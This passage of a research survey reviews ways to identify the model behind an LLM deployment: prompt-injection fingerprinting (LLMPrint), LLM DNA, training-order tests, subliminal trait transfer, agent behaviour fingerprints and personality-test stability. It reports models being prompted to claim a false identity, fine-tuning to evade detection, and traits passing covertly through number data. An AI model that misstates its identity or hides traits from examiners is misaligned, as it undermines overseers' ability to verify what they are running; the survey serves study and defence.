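Chat services normally wrap each message in a template that marks where the user's text ends and the reply begins. The model then starts a reply instead of continuing the text, so its first token probably reflects how it begins answers more than what it learned in pretraining. Using an instruction-tuned source with its own template raised the AUC only to 0.722. Next-token agreement is therefore a strong test when the examiner can send the model plain text, but a weak one through an ordinary chat endpoint.

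### LLMPrint: preferences between two words

Some prompts can make a model's preferences more distinctive than random fragments do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, ask the source to output a random word, and add a string of tokens that makes it slightly prefer one chosen word to another. They find the string by repeatedly replacing tokens to reduce this loss:

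$$-\log\sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-| + \beta\max\Big(0,\ \log\sum_{k} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the source's scores for the two words, the sum covers every other token, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The first term favours the chosen word, and the second keeps the preference small. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the first two terms balance when the chosen word is three times as likely as the other. The third term stops other tokens from crowding out both words.

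A small preference is more distinctive because an unrelated model could easily have the opposite one. Hu and colleagues make 300 such prompts and count how many of the resulting yes-or-no preferences the suspect model shares. They set the threshold from the scores of models known to be unrelated. If those scores averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 67%.

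LLMPrint identified 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned derivatives of five base models from text responses alone, with false positive rates of at most 1.5%. It identified 81% to 98% of quantized copies. Quantization usually changes a model less than fine-tuning does, yet quantized copies were harder to recognise for three of the five base models. This may be because LLMPrint relies on small preferences, which a slight change in the model's scores can reverse. Stemma instead uses preferences with large margins and distinguishes models by their unusual errors.

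The fine-tuned derivatives that LLMPrint missed had often lost much of their general ability. Those of Mistral-7B scored about 20% lower than the original on standard benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.516 for LLMPrint, but they used a third of the prompts and a fifth of the optimisation steps because the full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics processor. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the full method.

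Hu and colleagues also found that someone who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could fine-tune a copy to escape detection completely. Nearly all copies remained detectable when the person fine-tuning them knew only the general method and had to guess the word pairs.

### LLM DNA

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) maps many models at once instead of testing one pair. It gives every model the same 600 questions from six benchmarks, turns each answer into numbers with an embedding model, as LLMmap does, and joins the results into one long list. Multiplying this list by a fixed matrix of random numbers compresses it to a short one, the model's "DNA".

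Random compression works because it roughly preserves distances. Wu and colleagues require constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ with DNA $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$c_1\, d(f_1,f_2) \le \lVert \tau_1 - \tau_2\rVert \le c_2\, d(f_1,f_2)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two models' behaviour. If $c_1$ is 0.9 and $c_2$ is 1.1, two models whose behaviour is 10 apart have DNA between 9 and 11 apart. Wu and colleagues prove that such a representation exists for any finite set of models.

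This condition implies two properties, called inheritance and genetic determinism. Inheritance means that a small change in behaviour causes only a small change in DNA. But the proof cannot show that fine-tuning changes behaviour only slightly, which an owner would need to know. Genetic determinism means that models with similar DNA behave similarly. Despite its biological name, it does not mean that they have a common ancestor.

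Wu and colleagues computed the DNA of 305 models from 153 organisations and built a family tree from the distances. The tree broadly followed the order in which the models appeared and suggested undocumented relationships. It is useful for choosing which pairs to examine more closely, but as the Pythia example shows, models trained on similar text can behave alike without a common ancestor.

### The order of the training data

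Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for a trace that training on similar data cannot produce. Developers normally shuffle their training text, so two training runs on the same text use different random orders. A model also tends to memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training, so what it has memorized carries a faint record of the order.

The owner takes passages $x_i$ from the training data, with their positions $t_i$ in the training order, and measures how probable the suspect finds each one. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which measures how closely two rankings agree:

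$$\phi = \rho\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

The reference is an independent model. Dividing by its probabilities corrects for passages that any model can predict easily, such as a familiar legal notice.

If the suspect is independent of the owner's training run, every order of the passages is equally likely, whatever the passages contain. This gives the test an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as high as the one observed if the suspect were independent. Four passages have 24 possible orders, so if the suspect's probabilities rise in exactly the training order, the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%.

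The real correlations are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 passages and about $10^{-23}$ over a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia models, and all but four gave p-values of at most $10^{-8}$. Those four all had 1.4 billion parameters, but size alone cannot explain the results because other versions of that size passed easily. One of the four still had a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The other three had p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64, and fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. At each token, they were about as uncertain as if choosing among 90 or more equally likely options, compared with about 20 for their base models.

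Twelve fine-tuned versions of OLMo, another family with public training data, all gave p-values below $10^{-4}$, and nine gave p-values below $10^{-13}$. The trace also persisted through much more training. A Pythia checkpoint from step 140,000 still reflected the order of the first 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$.

The test distinguished the two independent Pythia-1.4b models that next-token agreement had confused. Pythia-1.4b gave a p-value of $10^{-23}$ for its own training order and 0.15 for the other model's. Pythia-2.8b-deduped showed no sign of the order of the deduplicated text, but matched the order of the original text with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, so its developers probably trained it on the original text by mistake.

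These strong results partly depend on unusually good reference models. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9b-deduped using Pythia-6.9b, an independent model trained on almost the same text, as the reference, and got a p-value of $10^{-19}$ from 20 million tokens. The p-value was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. Most developers don't have a reference model that similar to their own, and would need more passages.

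The owner also needs the record of the training order, which few companies publish. The test also requires the suspect's probabilities for given text. Many endpoints don't return these, but Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that the owner can estimate them by checking whether the suspect continues a passage with the right token. One try on each of 3 million passages was enough for a p-value of about $10^{-4}$ on OLMo-7B.

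A related test needs only published text. The owner repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from OLMo-2-7B, the median p-value was about 0.001, although the p-values in this test are approximate and varied widely between trials. Fine-tuning also weakens the test considerably.

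### Distillation

Distillation is the hard case for all of these methods because a student model need not inherit any of its teacher's weights. If a competitor trained a new model on answers from Tern-9B's endpoint, Tern's developer might object as strongly as if the competitor had taken the weights, but even a perfect lineage test would find no match.

Stemma's results don't show whether it can identify a distilled model's teacher, because Zhang and colleagues count each of their six distilled models as a relative of the model that supplied its starting weights. Shao and colleagues classify distilled models the same way.

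The overall results also don't show how well Stemma recognises the starting weights of distilled models. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 12 of the 98 related pairs. The benchmark contains 12 related pairs with a distilled suspect, and Stemma could have missed all, some or none of them.

A derivative model probably inherits some behaviours from its starting weights and others from the text used to fine-tune it. Sun and colleagues found that writing style follows the fine-tuning text. Unusual errors about subjects that the text never mentions are more likely to come from the starting weights, because they have no obvious way to pass from teacher to student. Errors that the teacher makes in the training text can pass to any student. An owner looking for distillation would therefore want shared mistakes on subjects that the competitor probably asked the owner's model about, but would still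 have to rule out that both models learned them from the same public source.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits that its text doesn't show. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

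The trait generally passed only between models with a common starting point. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not give it the same preference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, and they reportedly started from the same initial weights.

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' proof shows why the starting point matters. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let a little extra training change the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. On some input, this changes its output by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The two changes then satisfy:

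$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student can therefore never move against the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to owls. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different $J$, and most of the difference between the two outputs is unrelated to the teacher's extra training, so the product can just as easily be negative. The proof covers only a single small step, so the experiments are still needed to show that the effect survives ordinary fine-tuning.

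Later work reproduced the effect but found it fragile. Also in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too.

Subliminal learning could in principle help to identify a shared starting point. If a student learned an owner's hidden preference from nothing but numbers, it probably began with the same weights as the teacher. A student without the preference could still have learned everything else from the owner's model, because starting from other weights or learning from paraphrased prompts can keep the preference from transferring.

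## Is a model still recognisable inside an agent?

The fifth company in the example put Tern-9B inside a research agent. When that agent looks something up, the website it visits receives clicks, scrolling and a few typed search terms, but none of the model's answers. A site owner who wants to know which model is visiting has to infer it from the agent's actions, which the model only partly determines.

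### What the scaffold decides

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The scaffold runs the model in a cycle, and one turn goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the task, the tools on offer and as much of the history as it keeps.
2. The model replies with a request, for example to click on a certain point or run a test.
3. The scaffold checks the request, then carries it out or returns an error.
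4. The scaffold turns the result into a screenshot, page text or a summary, and adds it to the next prompt.
5. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or steps.

A model can choose only among the actions its scaffold offers, so no model will return to the previous page if the scaffold has no tool for doing so. If the scaffold runs the tests after every edit, every model in it will look careful.

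Scaffolds vary widely and change often. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven scaffolds, including one of about 100 lines and another that supports thirteen formats for editing files. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that developers update scaffolds much more often than they retrain models, and that an update can change the tools, context handling or stopping rule while the model stays the same.

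### Fourteen models on the web

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify a visiting model from its actions alone in *Known By Their Actions*. They ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in Midscene.js, a scaffold that shows the model a screenshot and turns its decisions into browser commands. The 1,050 tasks included two sets of questions to answer using Wikipedia (2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES) and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon (WebShop and DeepShop).

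A script in each page recorded every click, scroll, key press and change of page, and when it happened. The researchers computed 41 numbers from each session, such as the average pause between clicks, the depth of scrolling and the spread of clicks across the screen. XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the results of many small decision trees, performed best. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the average pause is longer than six seconds.

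They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it) with recall $R$ (the share of the model's sessions that the classifier found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a classifier attributes 50 sessions to a model, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 of the model's sessions, then $P$ is 80%, $R$ is 50% and F1 is 62%.

The abstract's figure of "up to 96%" is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop. A model's ability had little to do with how recognisable it was. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly and was identified with an F1 of 69%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and was identified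 with an F1 of 90%.

Recognising a model takes a fairly long visit. The average F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. F1 also depends on the number of candidate models, and was about 97% with only two.

The scores fell when the training and test sessions came from different tasks, even on the same website.

| Test tasks | Trained on the same tasks | Trained on the site's other tasks | Trained on both |
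|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | 79% | 50% | 81% |
| FRAMES | 75% | 41% | 77% |
| WebShop | 74% | 56% | 79% |
| DeepShop | 73% | 53% | 71% |

When the classifier was trained on one website and tested on another, F1 fell to 30% or less. The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-27B, whose F1 was above 90% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same set of Wikipedia questions, but 2% or less when it was trained on one set and tested on the other. A model with distinctive browsing habits would be unlikely to lose them all between two sets of questions on the same site. The model's server may have run at different speeds while the researchers collected the two sets, and the classifier may have learned the speed.

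### Changing the scaffold

Lugoloobi and colleagues then ran six of the models in a second scaffold, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's HTML text as well as a screenshot. Guessing among six models would be right about 17% of the time.

| Training sessions | Questions, Midscene.js | Questions, Browser Use | Shopping, Midscene.js | Shopping, Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 81% | 10% | 83% | 16% |
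| Browser Use | 10% | 80% | 21% | 81% |
| Both | 75% | 78% | 81% | 74% |

A classifier trained in one scaffold was useless in the other, where scores of 10% were lower than guessing. The new scaffold could have pushed most of the measurements outside the range that the classifier had learned, causing it to assign every session to just two or three of the six models. If it chose among those at random, it would score between 8% and 11%, so the models need not have swapped habits to produce the low scores.

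An invented example shows how training on both scaffolds can help so much. Suppose model A pauses for 4 seconds between clicks in the first scaffold and model B for 8. In the second scaffold, A pauses for 14 seconds and B for 10. A classifier trained only on the first learns that a pause under 6 seconds means A, so it attributes every session in the second to B. A classifier trained on both can learn that pauses under 9 seconds come from the first scaffold, where A is faster, and longer ones from the second, where B is faster.

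The model therefore leaves a signal in both scaffolds, but not necessarily the same one. The classifier may have learned a separate fingerprint for each scaffold, so the good results from mixed training don't show that the models have any habit that persists across scaffolds. To find such a habit, researchers would have to train the classifier on several scaffolds and test it on another. These browsing habits meet only one of the two requirements for a good probe, because they differ between models but do not stay alike within one model when its surroundings change.

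Changing the prompt had the same effect. The researchers tested four models in Browser Use, replacing the shopping instruction with a fixed procedure of searching once, inspecting results in order and avoiding revisiting pages. The F1 of a classifier trained on the original instruction fell from 92% to 44%. Retraining on the new instruction raised it to 96%, so the models were still easy to tell apart when they all had to follow the same procedure.

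### Timing and actions

The features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions were the variability of the pauses, the average pause between clicks and the delay before the first action. Each pause includes the time the model takes to compute its reply and the time the scaffold takes to prepare the next screenshot. A company can therefore shorten the pauses by moving to a faster server, without changing the model's weights.

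Timing is also easy to disguise. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the lost accuracy, and the retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked, how often it chose links and which keys it pressed.

Another experiment compared actions and timing more directly. The researchers served three of the models with two different programs for running weights, vLLM and SGLang, and kept the scaffold the same. A classifier that used only actions scored 70% to 73% when tested on the program it had not been trained on, barely below the 71% to 74% it scored when trained on both. A classifier that used only timing scored 80% to 85% on the unfamiliar program, against 93% to 94% when trained on both. The change affected actions less, but timing still identified the models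 better. The researchers did not vary the graphics processors or server locations, which could disturb timing more.

### Unknown visitors

A website will also receive visits from models its owner has never tested. To simulate this, the researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well a classifier could separate that model's sessions from those of the other 13. For most models the AUC was above about 0.60, which is better than chance but too low to be very useful. GPT-5.4 had the highest, 0.84 on 2WikiMultiHop.

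Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify on average when the classifier had been trained on it. When it was left out of training, the AUC for detecting it as unknown was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, including 0.38 on WebShop. On those three, the classifier tended to be more confident about its sessions than about those of models it had been trained on. Decision trees could produce this result. Suppose the slowest known model pauses for ten seconds on average, and a tree attributes every pause above eight seconds to it. An unknown model that pauses for thirty seconds would get the same label with the same confidence, although it resembles none of the known models.

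### When the examiner controls the scaffold

A website has to accept whatever scaffold its visitors use, but a programmer who runs a coding agent on their own computer with a remote model can choose the scaffold and keep it fixed. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, a test designed for the programmer's case. This Wang is not the Wang who was lead author on *Ghost in the Transformer*.

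LIDAR gives the agent three pairs of small programming tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same goal but differ in one controlled detail, such as an instruction or the response to a command. One pair tests whether the agent checks its work after an edit, another tests how it recovers from a temporary failure, and the third tests what it does when the specification and the tests disagree. Wang and colleagues combine features of individual runs and patterns across all six into one fingerprint, then compare it with reference fingerprints from known models.

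LIDAR was tested on 24 models in three agent scaffolds, OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. It named the right model in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the scaffold. It was much less reliable when the model could also be one from the same families that was not on its list of candidates. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on listed and unlisted models, was then about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

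Wang and colleagues fitted a separate set of references for each scaffold, so these figures do not show that a fingerprint transfers between scaffolds. They translated the records of all three scaffolds into a common vocabulary, so that "ran a test after editing" means the same thing in each. But a feature's typical values can still differ between scaffolds, like the pauses in the invented example. They also warn that the same model may act differently in different scaffolds.

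Separate references are a reasonable solution for a programmer checking a provider, since the provider cannot alter the scaffold on the programmer's computer. But an update that changes the scaffold's tools or stopping rule could make the references out of date, and the programmer would need to collect new ones from an endpoint known to serve the right model.

### Errors and repairs

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, use mistakes in tool calls to identify the model inside an agent. They ask the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle, into a tool's field. Models split the string into tokens differently, and some produce a malformed request, which the scaffold rejects with an error message. The model then tries to repair the request. One model may cut the string short, while another correctly escapes the problem character.

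The method records the first outcome $E$ and then the repairs $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ in order. For each candidate model $M$, it calculates how probable the whole trace $z$ of $L$ attempts would be:

$$P(z\mid M) = P(E\mid M)\,P(r_1\mid E,M)\prod_{t=2}^{L-1} P(r_t\mid r_{t-1},E,M)$$

Suppose models A and B both make a certain error 60% of the time. After the error, A shortens the string 70% of the time and, if that fails, shortens it again 80% of the time. B does so 20% and 30% of the time. A trace with the error and two shortenings has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 under A and 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036 under B, so it is about nine times as likely under A. AgentTrace adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over many strings, after adjusting for the length of each trace.

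With 50 strings per test, the method identified the right model among six in 96% of trials, even though every substitute model had a system prompt telling it to claim to be GPT-4o. Accuracy was 93% with 10 strings and 65% with one. All six models are from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

The first outcome alone gave 66.8% accuracy. The six models include two pairs from the same family, and the two models in each pair use the same tokenizer. A test that always identified the tokenizer and then guessed within the pairs would score 66.7%, so the first outcome probably revealed only the tokenizer. Counting the repairs while ignoring their order gave 77%. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from the order, which separated Llama 3 8B from Llama 3 70B in 93% of cases.

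Changes to the system prompt and temperature hardly affected the result, but Zhao and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed. The scaffold determines how strict the check is, what the error message says and how many attempts the model gets. As they acknowledge, a scaffold that cleans up the string before sending it, or stops after the first error, would remove some of the evidence.

### Rigid and open-ended scaffolds

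How recognisable a model can be inside an agent depends on how many decisions the scaffold leaves to it. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared public records of coding agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. One scaffold, Agentless, has the model find the fault, write a correction and check it in a fixed order, while another, SWE-agent, lets the model decide what to do next.

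Claude 3.5 was used in both Agentless and SWE-agent. In Agentless it took 13 steps on every task and followed the same procedure each time. In SWE-agent it averaged 33 steps, and its procedures varied as much as if it had chosen among 47 equally common ones. A program that predicted the next action from the earlier ones was right 82% of the time for Agentless and 50% for SWE-agent. In a scaffold as rigid as Agentless, the sequence of actions identifies the scaffold, so an examiner would have to look for signs of the model in the content of each step, such as the code it writes.

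Oderinwale measures the difference between two agents' habits with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two lists of frequencies $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures variety and is given in bits. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no action in common. If one agent only edits and another edits half the time and runs tests half the time, the divergence is 0.31.

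Claude 3.5's procedure diverged by 0.53 between the two scaffolds. Models from different generations of the same family diverged by 0.52 on average. Changing the scaffold therefore altered the procedure about as much as switching to an older or newer model in the same family, although this result comes from one model and an unusually rigid scaffold.

A classifier identified the agent behind a record with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for guessing. This is weaker evidence that models are recognisable than it seems, because Agentless and two other scaffolds each appear with only one model, and recognising the scaffold was enough to identify those agents. Among the models that shared the SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 4 was easy to recognise, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had F1 scores of only 20% to 30%.

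The smallest divergence, 0.25, was between Claude 3.7 and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 at work. Working habits, like writing style, can therefore pass to an unrelated model through its training data.

### Measuring the scaffold's effect separately

In a live run, a small early difference can lead two agents to different pages, where they face different choices. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every agent the same recorded history and calculating the probability the agent assigns to the recorded action at each step. The logarithms of these probabilities, minus their average, give the agent's position on a map with one coordinate per step.

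They placed 12 models in 12 scaffolds on such a map. The scaffolds combined three choices: how to present the history, whether to write a plan, and whether to reason before acting. On τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while talking to a user, the main direction of variation separated the models. Each scaffold component moved a model from its basic position $z(m,\text{base})$ by some displacement $\Delta$, and the displacements roughly added up:

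$$z(m,A+B) \approx z(m,\text{base}) + \Delta_A^{(m)} + \Delta_B^{(m)}$$

If a model starts at (10, 2), and planning moves it by (1, 3) while a different history format moves it by (2, −1), then its predicted position with both changes is (13, 4). Predicted and measured displacements had a median cosine similarity of 0.90 on τ-bench, 0.81 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

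These results are more encouraging than the failure to transfer between Midscene.js and Browser Use, but the tests are very different. All 12 scaffolds are variations on one design, and none of the agents had to act on its own choices. The method needs the model's probabilities for given text, as does the test based on the order of the training data.

To identify an unknown model, an examiner would also need a component to move every model in about the same way, so that its effect could be subtracted. Fujikawa and colleagues did not analyse this, though the displacements look roughly parallel in one of their plots. In a separate test on 100 models, those close together on the map tended to act alike, even when they came from different families. As with LLM DNA, a similar position does not prove a common origin.

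### Getting an agent to write

Two of the three LLMmap researchers later worked on *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to identify the model behind an agent that attacks computer systems. The defender sets up decoy services that hold something an attacker wants, such as a set of passwords. To get it, the agent has to state which model it runs on and fill in forms, for example by explaining a change to the system in writing. The defender sees only what the agent sends to the decoy, not its prompts or replies.

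Their method uses the declared name if it passes some basic checks. Otherwise it compares the wording of the forms with samples from known models and picks the closest. It identified the right model among 15 in 90% to 92% of cases, but this includes agents that gave their real name, so it doesn't measure the text alone. The researchers tested the text classifiers on scaffolds or kinds of task left out of training. When they told six models to give a false name, the declarations became unreliable, but the text still helped to identify the models.

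Writing may transfer better than clicks because the scaffold has less control over it. A scaffold determines which buttons an agent can press and how long each step takes, but it usually leaves the wording to the model. The evidence is indirect, since no experiment has compared text and clicks from the same agents in the same scaffolds.

Pasquini and colleagues also identify the scaffold. The decoy holds a connection open to measure how long the scaffold waits before timing out, checks whether several requests arrive at once, and sends a password to test whether the agent later uses a masked version. With these tests, they identified the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. A website could in principle identify the scaffold first and then use a classifier trained for it, which would avoid the failure that Lugoloobi and colleagues found.

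### Benchmark scores

A coding agent's benchmark score also depends on both the model and the scaffold. In Oderinwale's data, Claude 3.5 solved 23.9% of the tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 40.7% with Agentless. Both scaffolds attempted 289 of the same tasks.

| | Agentless solved it | Agentless failed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent solved it | 54 | 15 |
| SWE-agent failed | 63 | 157 |

If the scaffolds were equally good, a split as uneven as 63 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons. The 17-point gap is also much larger than the 6-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 within SWE-agent. But some of the difference could also come from the weights, because both models appear in the data as "Claude-3.5", a name that Anthropic used for two releases in 2024.

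A scaffold changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. If model A scores 40% in one scaffold and 50% in another, while model B scores 35% and 55%, A leads in the first and B in the second. There may be such a reversal in Oderinwale's figures. In a scaffold called Moatless, DeepSeek-V3 solved 30.7% of the tasks, which is more than Claude 3.5 solved in SWE-agent but less than it solved in Agentless. The figures don't include DeepSeek-V3 in either of those scaffolds, so it is unclear from them which model would do better under equal conditions.

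Answering that question requires running every model in every scaffold. Fujikawa and colleagues list several studies from 2026 that do this, including *Harness-Bench*. They also cite Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* for the finding that scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in token use and in how they fail. Testing all models in one common scaffold may favour some of them, because *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* reports that some developers train their models for use with a particular scaffold.

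A change in score is therefore weak evidence that a provider has switched models. A customer whose coding agent suddenly solves fewer problems may suspect that the provider has substituted a cheaper model, when the cause is an automatic scaffold update. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* isolates the scaffold's effect by running 35 releases of a scaffold with the same model. To check whether the update is the cause, the customer can run the previous scaffold release with the current endpoint. If the score recovers, the update was probably responsible. If it stays low, the cause is more likely to be the model or how the provider serves it.

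## Do personality, values and safety behaviour stay the same across contexts?

Users often describe one chatbot as warm and another as blunt. If a model kept its character in every deployment, a passenger could compare Milo's manner with Tern-9B's and guess that Milo runs on Tern-9B. Researchers have looked for stable traits with personality questionnaires, value surveys and choice experiments. Their results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "stable" in different senses.

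### Four kinds of stability

A model's answers can stay the same in one of these ways and not in another:

- **On repetition:** the examiner sends the same prompt again in a new conversation.
- **Under rewording:** the examiner asks the same thing in different words, or lists the answer options in a different order.
- **Across situations:** the model gets the same question while doing a different task or after reading about different circumstances.
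- **Over a long conversation:** the examiner asks again after many turns of talk.

Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability, which is consistency when the same test is repeated, from parallel-forms reliability, which is consistency across equivalent versions of a test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking test-retest reliability even at temperature zero, because small arithmetic differences and unannounced model updates can still change the answers.

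An average can hide large differences between situations. Suppose an examiner gives two models a conscientiousness questionnaire, scored from 12 to 60, and every score repeats to within a point.

| Situation in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| Before an exam | 46 | 58 |
| After losing a job | 44 | 32 |
| On a train | 45 | 45 |
| Average | 45 | 45 |

A and B have the same average score, but A's scores span 2 points and B's span 26. Repeating the questionnaire without specifying a situation would not show this difference.

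Adding up answers can also hide how much they change when the same questions are repeated. If a model is equally likely to answer 3 or 4 to each of 12 questions, two runs will disagree on about half of them, but the total will have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points.

### PTCBench: a steady baseline that moves with the situation

Yu, Ma and colleagues (*PTCBENCH*, 2026) measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave a standard questionnaire to four models and two agent scaffolds. In a neutral setting, the scores barely changed over five trials. They then told each system that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job, and compared the new scores with the neutral ones.

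Places had moderate effects on the bare models. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points, and some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's traits rose by up to 10. Life events could have larger effects. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, while three of Claude Sonnet 4's traits moved by more than 12 points.

Both scaffolds ran GPT-4o-mini, but conscientiousness fell by about 4 to 6 points across the places in CAMEL and by nearly 20 in several of them in AutoGen. The model's measured stability therefore depended on the program around it.

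The summary figures are hard to interpret. In them, Claude Sonnet 4's average change after a divorce is only 0.07. Rises and falls may have cancelled out in the average, but that probably wouldn't explain the whole gap, and the paper doesn't make the calculation clear.

The prompts also told the models to consider the situation, so a model that reports more anxiety after reading that it has lost its job may just be following that instruction. GPT-4o-mini followed more direct instructions closely. When Yu and colleagues assigned it high, medium or low extraversion, it scored 52.5, 34.9 and 20.9 respectively.

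### Why questionnaires give conflicting results

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models' personality scores varied more between sittings than people's did, and that rewording the questions also changed the models' answers. They concluded that a model's personality is "distributed", meaning that it depends on the input, rather than fixed like a person's.

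Small changes in format can also affect test results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models had great difficulty keeping their answers when the researchers reversed the answer options, although replacing a colon with a question mark had little effect. In *CAPE* (2025), changing the order of the questions shifted the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but not those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

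Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, offer an explanation for how a score can be repeatable and still not measure personality. Some respondents tend to choose high or low numbers whatever the question. To separate this response bias from the trait, a questionnaire needs items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, for example, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less. Meyer and colleagues model the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as:

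$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for items like the first and −1 for reversed items like the second. If $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, the estimates are:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

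On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4 on items about worrying and 2 on items about being calm has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. Both would score 4 on a questionnaire with only the items about worrying.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, bias, meaning a tendency to answer similarly whatever the item says, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. This share is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation across respondents between their average answer to items worded towards a trait and their average answer to items worded against it. For neuroticism, $\rho$ was +0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, which gives shares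 of 84% and 9%.

The models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint, where a respondent with no trait at all would score. These scores suggest that the high share did not arise from every model having the same strong personality, which would also make the traits hardly differ. Commercial models had less bias than open-weight ones, but more than the average person.

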